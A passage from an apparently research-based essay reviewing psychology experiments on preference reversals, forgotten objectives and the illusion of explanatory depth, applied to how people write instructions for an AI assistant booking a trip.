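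### Preference reversals

Choice blindness depends on deception. Two honest questions about the same options can also produce contradictory answers. Take these two bets:

| Bet | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | €4 with probability 35/36 | €1 with probability 1/36 | €3.86 |
| Long shot | €16 with probability 11/36 | €1.50 with probability 25/36 | €3.85 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays. For the long shot it is (11/36 × 16) − (25/36 × 1.50), or about 3.85, so the two bets have almost the same expected value. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose the safe bet from such a pair but put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

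A common explanation is that people focus mostly on the odds when they choose between bets, but when they price a bet, they start from the prize and lower it to allow for the odds. Suppose someone makes only nine-tenths of the reduction that the odds justify. The full reduction for the safe bet is only 14 cents, from €4 to €3.86, so this person prices it at about €3.90. The full reduction for the long shot is €12.15, so falling a tenth short leaves its price at about €5.10, well above the safe bet's.

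The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals came from careless answers or a lack of incentives, and tried to eliminate them. In the experiments they published in 1979, people still reversed their preferences when playing for real money.

In a preference reversal, the person answers each question as they normally answer questions of that kind, and could give a sensible reason for each answer ("it almost always pays", "it could pay a lot"). This differs from a slip, which a person would correct after a moment's thought or make as often in one direction as the other. An agent will buy them the safe bet if they state their goal by choosing, but the long shot if they state it by naming prices.

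The two answers can't both be a good guide to what the bets are worth to the person, because someone who acted on both would lose money. They would buy the long shot for €5.10, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for €3.90, leaving them €1.20 poorer and holding neither bet. The loss doesn't show which answer to give up.

This is a problem for the model by Jeon and colleagues, which treats everything a principal does as noisy evidence about a single reward. More answers reduce random noise, but a thousand prices would only make an agent surer that the person prefers the long shot, and a thousand choices would make it surer of the opposite.

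### Thinking about reasons before choosing

Written instructions also differ from choices because the principal has to put what they want into words. *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, tested whether this can change the preference itself. Participants evaluated two types of poster and chose one to take home. The researchers asked some of them to think first about why they liked or disliked each type. These participants tended to choose a different type from the other participants, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

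Wilson and colleagues suggested that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to describe, which may not be the ones that made them like a poster. They proposed that this changes people's opinions long enough to affect their choice, but the original feeling later returns. If so, a careful written brief could be a worse guide to what someone will enjoy than a quick choice.

This result does not necessarily apply to every brief, because the experiment involved a matter of taste, where much of what people like is hard to put into words. A consultant who thinks about why they are travelling to Lisbon might benefit by remembering the birthday on Saturday. Satisfaction is also only one reference standard, and a person might have good reasons to choose something they enjoy less.

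### Judging the same moral cases repeatedly

Preferences might also change from one day to the next even when the question stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including the years of life they would gain, the number of children who depended on them, and their past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session and could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats.

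Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the average rate of changed answers was between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. This rate is how often each person departed from their own most common answer, so someone who picked patient A in eight of ten showings and patient B in two would have a rate of 20%. The measure understates how often two answers conflict. In this example, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers combine an A with a B, so two answers taken at random would disagree 36% of the time.

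People were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. They changed their answers more often when the features favoured different patients, and when people seemed to be weighing many features at once. Purely random changes, such as those caused by pressing the wrong button, shouldn't have depended on the difficulty of the case.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. One group, whose answers were relatively stable, came to rely more on their most important feature over the sessions. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered most. An AI system meant to follow their values should ignore the change if they were tired and adopt it if they had worked out what mattered,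 but their choices alone don't show which happened.

The researchers asked the people who finished all five sessions to score and rank the features by their influence, and gave them the option of describing their strategy in words. They then compared these reports with each feature's importance in the fitted models. They reported how the gap between the two differed across groups of participants, but not its overall size, so the results can't be compared with the correlations that Morris and colleagues found. Surprisingly, the scores were furthest from the fitted importance among people whose answers were most stable. These people relied on few features but reported that more had mattered.

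The difference was only borderline significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in the rankings or the written descriptions. The result doesn't support the idea that people who answer consistently know better why they do so, and a principal who has always wanted the same thing could still misdescribe it.

### Constructed preferences and noisy measurements

One interpretation of these experiments is that people have stable values, which every question measures imperfectly. Another is that people often have no ready answer and form a preference while responding. Slovic defended this second view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), arguing that people work out an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads.

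A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $y_{kj}$ be the $j$-th answer a person gives through channel $k$:

$$y_{kj} = v + b_k + e_{kj}$$

Here $v$ is how much more the person values one option than another, $b_k$ is the amount the channel adds to every answer, and $e_{kj}$ is random error. Averaging many answers removes the error but leaves $b_k$. People who believe in stable values think that $v$ is real and that researchers should estimate $b_k$ and subtract it, while those who believe preferences are constructed think that only the sum $v + b_k$ corresponds to anything in the person's mind.

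Answers alone can't separate a person's stable value $v$ from the push $b_k$ that each channel adds, because the answers would be exactly the same if $v$ were one unit higher and every $b_k$ one unit lower. A researcher has to assume that some channel has no push, or use another reference standard, such as what the person accepts after seeing the contradiction. Preference reversals therefore don't refute stable values, but they do show that recovering those values takes more than a large number of answers.

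Changes within a single channel are easier to explain as noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human judgements that companies use to train language models, gives the example of someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. It may be reasonable to call this a weak preference for A, even if the person constructs it anew each time.

Hall and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which an opinion isn't real if the person will endorse its opposite moments later. They were reluctant to accept it because it would imply that about half of Swedes have no opinion on the most prominent current moral issues. They were also dissatisfied with blaming the questionnaire, because many participants defended the reversed opinions convincingly.

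In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff proposed that people may have definite values for familiar matters they have thought about often, but only general values for unfamiliar ones, from which they still have to derive an answer. A questioner should avoid influencing an answer that already exists. But when the person hasn't formed one yet, a neutral questioner may simply record the first thing that comes to mind, and the person might be better served by someone who suggests other ways of looking at the problem.

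The experiments fit this middle position fairly well. Argentine voters left many reversed answers uncorrected but still supported the same candidate, and they more readily rejected reversals on the issues most central to their side's politics. The kidney judgements were most stable where there was little to trade off. A principal probably has a firm view on whether to be home for a birthday, but a much less firm one on how many euros an hour of sleep is worth.

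### What it would mean to judge a preference accurately

If people have stable values, metacognitive accuracy has its ordinary meaning. If the person who picked patient A eight times out of ten really prefers A, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, so they would be well calibrated if their confidence averaged 80%. They would have good resolution if they were more confident the eight times they picked A than the two times they didn't.

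If a person constructs a preference when asked, there is no earlier answer to match, but they can still predict whether they would say the same thing tomorrow, say it if the question took another form, and stand by it after seeing both answers. Suppose the consultant tells the assistant that a direct flight is worth an extra €150, then picks a flight with one stop to save €100. On the view that the preference already existed, at least one of the statement and the choice was mistaken. On the view that the consultant constructed it, they judged well if they had warned the assistant that they might feel differently once they saw real flights.

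The 84% who wrongly believed they would notice a swap were making this kind of prediction, and it would count as a failure on either view if they really had noticed nothing. People's general impressions of themselves were no better a guide in Sweden, where neither strong moral opinions nor political certainty predicted who would correct a false answer.

Grassi and colleagues found that people's confidence in a particular choice predicted which swaps they reported at the time much better than which ones they could identify afterwards. Confident people may have been more willing to say that something was wrong but no better at noticing it.

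## Experiments on the objectives people forget to list

The consultant who left the birthday out of the email never doubted wanting to be home for it. People can be sure of a goal and still leave it out of their instructions. Decision analysts, who help people and organizations make hard choices, have measured how much people leave out when they list their own objectives. One of their experiments also gives indirect evidence about whether people notice the omissions.

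### The 2008 studies

In three studies by Bond and colleagues, people listed their objectives, ticked items on a master list of about 30, and matched the two lists to find their recognised objectives. One broad objective could match several ticked items. Participants then ranked or rated the importance of the ticked items.

In the first two studies, business students imagined choosing a business school, as they had all recently done. In the third, students were in the middle of choosing a summer internship and had a week to think about their objectives before sending in a list. The researchers told them to come back to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder after about three days.

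| Averages per person | Study 1 (62 people) | Study 2 (70 people) | Study 3 (28 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked items that matched the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised objectives | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

People had left out more than half of the objectives they later ticked, including important ones. In Study 1, 71% of participants had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one. They ranked the objectives right after matching them, when they could easily see which ones they had thought of themselves, and they might have favoured those. In Study 2, participants did the ranking by email about a week later, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five and 35% had missed the most important one.

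The week of reflection in Study 3 didn't close the gap. It may have narrowed it, but there is no way to tell because the study had no comparison group that wrote its lists on the spot.

Ralph Keeney, one of the three researchers, had seen something similar as a consultant to Seagate Software, which Seagate had assembled from about a dozen smaller firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them correct a written list afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, of which each executive had named between 8 and 23, with an average of 14, or 36%.

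The managers agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. But they didn't tick items one by one as the students had, so the 36% figure depends on the assumption that every manager held all 39 objectives. Some may have left a topic out because it was a colleague's responsibility.

### Whether people hold the objectives they tick

A master list might give people new objectives as well as remind them of ones they forgot. Reading "home by the weekend" reminds the consultant of the birthday, but reading "time to see the city" may give them a wish they never had. They would tick both items, so the ticks don't show which objectives they had forgotten and which came from the list.

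People ticked only about half of each master list. Study 3 also tested the objection by asking participants to rate objectives from 1 to 9 about five days after the ticking. The researchers included the bogus objective, about mentoring other employees, and a baseline, "helps me improve my communication skills", which was a reasonable item from the master list that only five people had ticked.

| Objective | Average importance |
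|---|---|
| Bogus | 2.9 |
| Baseline | 4.7 |
| Recognised | 6.8 |
| On the person's own list | 7.4 |

Comparing the ratings with the baseline is more useful. If people give a baseline rating of 4.7 to a sensible objective that most of them had passed over, then recognised objectives scored 2.1 points above the baseline and those people had thought of themselves scored 2.7 points above. By this measure, a forgotten objective mattered almost four-fifths as much as a remembered one.

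The bogus objective appeared only in the rating task, so nobody had the chance to tick it on the master list. Its low rating therefore doesn't show that people would have left a plausible decoy unticked. The five-day delay makes people less likely to remember which objectives were their own idea, but an objective they picked up from the list could still appeal to them after the delay.

Bond and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that omitting objectives made anyone's decision worse. A person can sincerely tick an objective that would never change their choice. In a study by Morris and colleagues, about half of the people choosing homes based their decision on only one of the nine attributes they were shown.

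The counts also depend on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate items for landing a prestigious internship, working at a respected company, enhancing one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers. A student who forgot about prestige could be counted as missing several objectives. The loose matching has the opposite effect. So "more than half" is a rough figure, but it would take a lot of double counting to explain why most people missed one of their top five.

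People may also be less committed to goals that someone else words for them. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had 470 people reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while others received three goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and measurable, but people felt less ownership of them and rated them less important. Two weeks later, 73% of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those who received the model's goals.

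A person can agree with a goal and still feel less committed to it because they didn't write it, so this result doesn't show that the model got people's goals wrong. Ticking an item also leaves more of the judgement to the person than receiving a finished goal does. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a ticked item as equal to an objective that someone volunteers.

### Narrow and shallow thinking

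Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, considered two explanations for why people leave out so many objectives. People may think too narrowly, listing only one or two kinds of objective, or too shallowly, stopping before they have listed all their objectives of any one kind.

In the first study, students listed their objectives for buying a poster, ticked the ones that applied to them on a master list, and explained why they had left so many off their own lists. About 49% of the usable answers described narrow thinking ("got too focused") and 36% described shallow thinking ("not thinking it through"). Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that such answers may only show which causes of forgetting seem plausible to people.

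The researchers then reanalysed the 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each person by how many objectives that person had thought of unaided. In the first study, people had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category, compared with the 1.84 expected if they had drawn equally on all four. In their worst category they had thought of 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36. Bond and colleagues took this as strong evidence of narrow thinking.

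But this comparison is biased, because some category always comes out best by luck. Suppose someone ticks three items in each of four categories and had an even chance of thinking of each one. On average they would have thought of 1.5 items per category, but 2.35 in their best category and 0.65 in their worst. Those differences of 0.85 from the average are slightly larger than the ones in the data. The real categories weren't equal in size, so the example is only approximate, but chance could account for much or all of the pattern.

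If people leave out objectives because they think too narrowly, category headings should help, but they helped only partly. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for their dissertation topic. Given headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added 4.5 more, which they rated almost as important as the first ones (7.3 against 7.7). But the students also had a second attempt, which might have helped even without headings.

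The next study removed the second attempt. In it, 158 new business students listed their objectives for choosing a school. They used a blank page, a page with headings, or a page that began with four examples.

| Averages per person | Blank page | Headings | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives listed | 9.2 | 12.7 | 10.5 (adjusted for the examples) |
| Recognised objectives | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

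People given headings wrote longer lists, but the master list revealed just as many objectives they had missed. They seem to have written more specific objectives without covering a wider range.

Examples appear to have made people omit more objectives. This resembles part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a list makes it harder to recall the rest. The four examples were school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course, so they may have kept people thinking about academic standing instead of cost or family. Some of the effect could also come from the scoring. Bond and colleagues don't explain whether participants could match a ticked item to a printed example. If they couldn't, about two of the three extra omissions might be objectives they would have written down had the page not already listed them.

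### Asking people to check their list

The third experiment in the 2010 paper comes closest to testing whether people know that their list is incomplete. In it, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for a summer internship. Students who had already chosen an internship did no better than those still looking. Each student then tried again with one of six instructions.

One group was asked only to review their list and add anything appropriate that they had missed. The other five groups first read a warning that, according to research, people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at first, the missing ones are just as important as the ones they list, and most people can find more without much extra effort. These groups were then asked to think a little more deeply.

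| Instruction | Added at least one objective | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 20.0% | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 87.7% | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 86.5% | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 94.0% | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 86.7% | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any, with category headings | 81.4% | 3.56 |

Students in the first two groups had just done the same task and were randomly assigned different instructions. Those who were only asked to review their list could therefore presumably have found about three more objectives, as the warned students did. Yet four in five added nothing, even though the request had raised the possibility that they had missed something. The simplest explanation is that people glance over their list, see nothing wrong with what is there, and assume it is complete unless they have a specific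 reason to doubt it.

The students rated the objectives they added about as important as their original ones (7.23 versus 7.28). Few students added objectives without a warning, but those who did added 2.75 on average, close to the 3.16 among warned students who added any. This suggests that the main difficulty is starting to search again, although people who search unprompted may be unusual.

But nobody in this experiment reported how complete they thought their list was, and the warning changed more than that belief. The researchers also used it to tell people that more thought would pay off and to ask for more of it. A student might have believed that their list was only 60% complete, decided that this was good enough for a course assignment, and changed their mind when the researchers asked for more effort. The targets show that the request itself matters. People listed about 0.3 more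 objectives for each additional one the researchers asked for, although there is no reason to think that a target of nine made them less confident in their first list than a target of three.

A direct test would be to ask people, before they see the master list, what share of their objectives they have written down. Comparing their answers with the shares they had actually listed would measure calibration and, with enough people, resolution. Bond and colleagues asked students in the dissertation study how complete they believed their list was after the second attempt, but didn't report the answers. In the poster study, 92% said that their list was incomplete. By then they had seen the master list and had read in the question that people are often surprised by how much they miss, so their answers don't show what they believed beforehand.

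The experiment is better evidence about what to do. An assistant who ends a briefing with "Anything else?" is asking the consultant for much the same thing as a plain review, so a "no" is little evidence that nothing is missing. Bond and colleagues recommend telling people that their list is probably missing important objectives and challenging them to roughly double it. Even after the more successful interventions, people identified many more objectives when shown a master list.

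### Public planning and AI-generated lists

People are no better at listing their options than at listing their objectives. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people identified less than half of the alternatives open to them in important personal decisions, and that the ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they identified.

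*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) surveyed 71 stakeholders in five decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. Without help, the stakeholders named an average of 3.3 objectives. The researchers tried category headings, an exercise in taking another person's perspective, and a master list. Only the master list helped substantially, raising the average to 12 objectives.

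Ticking objectives on a list is easier than writing them down, and a detailed list inflates the count. The number of categories covered is less affected by this, and it rose from 2.9 to 5.3. The weak result for headings also agrees with the business-school study, so narrow thinking seems less likely to be the whole explanation. Where no master list exists, other people can supply one. Five to nine participants were enough to produce all of the 30 to 38 distinct objectives in each decision.

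A language model can write a master list in seconds. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared such lists with ones that decision analysts had published for six organizational and policy problems. The model's lists had a median completeness score of 2.75 out of 7. The model produced 20 objectives for evacuating large buildings, but none about the risk to rescuers. Keeney, whose published list was the standard in that case, still thought the model's lists were better than most individuals could create.

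The scores come from GPT-4o mini, a small model. Current models are far better, so the scores are a poor guide to how complete an AI-generated list would be now. No one in the study ticked the objectives they held, so we also don't know how many forgotten objectives such a list would recover. Simon and Siebert advise people to write their own list first so that the model's suggestions don't anchor them. The experiment with four examples supports that advice, however good the model is.

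Another use of AI is to show people options and let them discover what they care about. Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*, built a tool that generates eight options for a decision, has the user keep three, and suggests criteria that might explain the choice. They tried it with 11 people and didn't count the criteria people omitted. Users kept thinking of new criteria while looking at the options, but they had forgotten most of them by the time they had to list them on the next screen.

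## Experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth

Besides remembering their objectives, principals have to judge whether the instructions they wrote will work. The consultant who asks for "nothing too expensive" assumes those words will lead the assistant to a trip the employer will pay for. This is a belief about how something works, and people often overrate their understanding of how things work. Psychologists call this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, someone may feel they know how a zipper works until they try to explain how it joins two pieces of fabric.

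### The original experiments

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002. They first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of what a shallow, partial and deep understanding of a crossbow would look like. According to the summary by Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as can openers and zippers. For four of the items, they went on to do the following:

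1. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, and rated their understanding again.
2. They answered a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave another rating. In a later study, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber.
3. They read an expert's explanation and, in light of it, rated how well they had understood the item to begin with.
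4. They rated how well they understood it now.

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) reports that people's ratings of what they had known fell strongly at each step, and that many were shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor give the size of the effect, later calculated from two of the original studies, as a Cohen's d of 0.49. This means the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings typically varied.

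People judged other kinds of knowledge more accurately. Their ratings dropped much less for facts, such as capital cities, and for narratives, such as film plots, and did not drop at all for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is more than general overconfidence. However, the result for film plots may not be reliable. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports a drop for familiar film plots, but again none for common procedures.

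A drop in ratings shows that people changed their minds, but it doesn't prove that the lower rating is correct. These experiments also don't measure calibration, because a rating of 5 isn't a prediction that can turn out true or false. As a partial check, the thesis used ChatGPT to grade the explanations. Ratings fell more for people who had overrated themselves more relative to the quality of their explanations, so the drop seems to reflect a real error, at least in part.

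### Why people overrate their understanding

Ylikoski summarizes four causes that Keil suggested for the illusion. People may mistake what they could work out by looking at an object for something they already know. They may understand a thing at one level and assume that they understand the level below, so that knowing what a car's brakes do feels like knowing what the brake lines and pads do. Explanations have no obvious end point, so it is hard for people to test whether their own are complete. And people seldom have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

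The wording of the question may also mislead people. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know what to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help. Someone asked to rate their understanding of a zipper may likewise rate how well they can use one.

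Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea with 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of objects, as in the original experiments, and others rated their understanding of the objects' physical workings. Asking about the physical workings eliminated the illusion for an air pump and reduced it for a zipper. Much of the illusion may therefore come from people answering one question before they explain and a different one afterwards. This probably doesn't account for all of it, because in two experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), the instructions told people to rate their ability to give an unbroken chain of causes from start to finish, and their ratings still fell after they tried to give one.

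People can overestimate their own understanding of something because other people understand it. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, by Julianne Wilson, describes research in which people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when told that scientists understood them. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that the illusion was larger for topics people think they ought to know about. But in their 2024 experiment, which analysed 255 students' ratings of historical events, they found no direct effect of this kind.

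### Explaining how policies work

Explaining a policy might make people less sure of their position on it if they feel sure because they think they understand the policy. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After each participant explained how two of the policies would work, the average rating for those policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

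Their positions also became slightly more moderate. The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 to 3. Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have felt obliged to back down after writing a poor explanation, so the researchers had a separate group give their positions only after explaining. That group's average extremity was 1.19.

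A second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position on it. Listing reasons lowered people's ratings of their understanding much less than explaining did, and left their positions unchanged. In a third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the issue. Those with strong positions were less likely to donate after explaining the policy than after listing reasons.

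The effect of explaining a policy on people's political positions has not held up well. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists two failed attempts to replicate *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, one by Crawford and Ruscio in 2021 and one by Walker and colleagues in 2023. Crawford and Ruscio publicly registered their plans, then repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but none of the key effects on their positions was statistically significant.

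In 2022, Marc-Lluís Vives and Steven Sloman, one of the original four researchers, found that explaining changed people's views on issues they judged by consequences, but not on issues involving protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. This distinction makes sense, since someone who opposes a policy on principle doesn't need to know how it works. But it may not explain the failed replications. These stayed close to the original experiments, so people would have to have come to see much the same policies as matters of principle.

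The drop in rated understanding is therefore much better established than any change in what people want. That would be fine for a principal. A consultant who explains how an email will lead to a good trip might discover a problem with the email and still want the trip as much as before.

The contrast between reasons and mechanisms matters here too. If an assistant asks "Why Wednesday?", the consultant may answer that they are giving a talk the next day. That is a good reason, but they can give it without considering whether a flight that lands at midnight leaves enough time to sleep. Asking how a Wednesday flight will get them to the talk well rested would better test whether they have thought the plan through.

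### Explaining something unrelated

The usual account of these experiments is that trying to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it. If so, explaining a zipper should lower people's confidence about zippers but not about snow. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having people rate their understanding of six items, explain one, and rate all six again. The items were mechanical devices in the first two experiments. In the third, they were two devices, two natural phenomena and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

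| Average drop in rating (scale of 1 to 7) | Experiment 1 (240 people) | Experiment 2 (327 people) | Experiment 3 (264 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item the person explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The five other items | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six items, after copying a text | – | 0.19 | 0.15 |

People lost at least as much confidence about the items they hadn't explained. In the third experiment, those who explained how a speedometer works felt afterward that they understood speedometers slightly better and everything else worse.

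The comparison group's results are just as much of a problem for the usual account. Ratings fell even when people simply rated the same items twice, perhaps because they took the repeated question as a hint that they had exaggerated. After subtracting that drop, explaining an item lowered its rating by only 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. Meyers and colleagues note that comparison groups in earlier studies had usually shown no drop, so the problem may not affect all of the older results. But any study without a comparison group could have overstated the effect.

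Julianne Wilson objected that rating all six items on one page encourages people to compare them. In Wilson's experiment, participants explained six of 12 devices, and their ratings of the other six fell further than their ratings of the ones they had explained. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later, and it extended to devices people hadn't seen before.

This may be because failing to explain one thing reminds people how little they know about others, or because the illusion is ordinary overconfidence after all. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* argues that explaining an item shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The grading by ChatGPT supports this, since how far people had overrated themselves was related to the drop in their ratings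 for items they had explained, but not for the others. The thesis also found that the illusion vanished when the list included common procedures, so the ratings seem to depend a good deal on what else people are rating.

For someone with ten briefs to check, a general loss of confidence could improve calibration, but only noticing the gaps in a particular brief would improve resolution. A consultant who feels less sure of an email after explaining how it will work may have noticed a problem with it, or may just feel the same doubt they would have felt after explaining how a helicopter works.

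### Answers from chatbots

People may also mistake information they can easily look up for their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to get. *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested whether chatbots have this effect. 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first asked a version of ChatGPT the questions and got answers the researchers had checked in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third got no material.

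The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. Those students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who read the same texts directly. Since the information was identical, the difference probably came from how the students got it, and a more capable model would not necessarily have helped. It is less clear whether the chatbot made them more confident, because the gap could have grown either from higher predictions or from students correctly giving low ratings to worse explanations. The result also needs repeating, since the study had 102 students split across three groups.

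Similarly, a principal who drafts a brief with a language model could end up with a clear, fluent text that they understand less well than if they had worked it out themselves. But the experiment is only suggestive, because the students were learning about a topic rather than describing what they wanted.

### Whether the illusion extends to goals

Knowing what one wants could resemble knowing a fact, a procedure or a mechanism. The original experiments suggest that how accurately people judge this knowledge would depend on which kind it resembles. The trip to Lisbon involves all three kinds.

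| What the consultant believes | Closest kind of knowledge | Predicted illusion |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to be home on Saturday" | Fact | Small |
| "I can describe how I normally book a trip" | Procedure | None |
| "Asking for 'nothing too expensive' will keep the fare within what my employer repays" | Mechanism | Large |
| "Flying on Wednesday will leave me rested for the talk" | Mechanism | Large |

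On this view, people should be fairly good at judging whether they know what they want, and worse at judging whether their description of it is good enough to get it. But people who overestimate their knowledge of facts only slightly can still leave things out.

Most specifications contain causal claims, even when they look like plain statements of preference. A €400 limit on a flight is useful only if it keeps the cost down without pushing the assistant towards a dawn departure with two stops. Someone who writes a reward function assumes that the highest-scoring behaviour will be what they want, including in situations they haven't imagined. Someone who gives a demonstration assumes that the learner will copy the features that mattered and ignore the rest. A principal who compares results only has to say which is better, but still relies on the agent to draw the right lesson.

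The consultant's choice of channel, an email or a forwarded itinerary, also depends on a causal belief about how the assistant will turn each into a booking. If the illusion extends to such beliefs, people will feel that they know why their preferred channel works when they don't. They might still choose correctly if they overrate every channel equally.

Keil's four causes of the illusion give some reason to expect it when people write briefs. Principals know what a brief is for, which can feel like knowing how it will work. It isn't obvious when a brief is complete. People rarely have to spell out how their instructions will produce a result. And a brief works partly through what the recipient knows, which the principal can't observe. Ylikoski makes a similar point about scientists, who often have to rely on colleagues in other fields but can't tell from their own sense of understanding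 what those colleagues understand.

Expertise may not help people much in judging how well they can explain something. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. People who consider themselves the experts on their own goals could likewise overestimate how well they can specify them.

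But there are good reasons to doubt that the illusion applies as strongly to specifying goals. People have information about their own wishes that they don't have about zippers, and the choosers studied by Morris and colleagues reported the weights behind their choices better than observers did. A principal can also rely on a mechanism without understanding it, just as a driver can stop a car without knowing about brake lines. A consultant who has emailed the same assistant fifty times can judge from past results, and writing to that assistant may have become a familiar procedure, like cooking pasta. The illusion should then matter most when the recipient or the task is new.

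An expert can say what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain, but if people construct some preferences as they go, trying to explain a goal may change what they want. A lower rating of their understanding afterwards could then mean that they have begun to reconsider the goal rather than that they had misunderstood it.

No participant in these experiments was asked to explain how a statement of their own goals would produce the result they wanted, so the experiments don't show whether the illusion extends to goals. The argument that it does rests on analogy, and it is stronger for the parts of a brief about cause and effect than for the wishes behind it.

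In a direct test, people could write a brief and rate its chance of success, then explain step by step how the recipient would get from the brief to the result, and rate it again. Someone would then carry out the brief. Some participants would explain how a helicopter works instead of explaining their brief, and others would copy out a text. If explaining a brief helps people judge whether it will work, their confidence should fall more for briefs that fail than for briefs that succeed, and this difference should be larger than in the helicopter group.

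## What expert knowledge elicitation shows about omission and overconfidence

Hospitals need surgeons to explain operations to trainees, and governments need scientists to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Expert knowledge elicitation is a set of methods for getting such knowledge into a usable form. People who do this work have found that specialists leave out much of what they do when they explain their work, and are often too sure of their estimates. They have also developed ways to deal with both problems even when the specialists don't notice them.

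### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to reproduce specialists' judgement in expert systems, which consisted largely of if-then rules. They interviewed specialists to get the rules, but the rules often failed on cases the same specialists could handle easily. Finding out what was missing took so long that programmers called it the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

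The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already described the problem in the 1960s, when he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. He called this tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but can't fully put into words. For example, most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but couldn't describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it.

Expertise can make the problem worse. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues explain in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008) that learners begin with facts they can state, and years of practice turn these into skills that need little conscious attention. Surgeons get faster, but the steps blend together and they can no longer list them all. This differs from forgetting the birthday, which the consultant could state as soon as anyone mentioned it.

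### Cognitive task analysis

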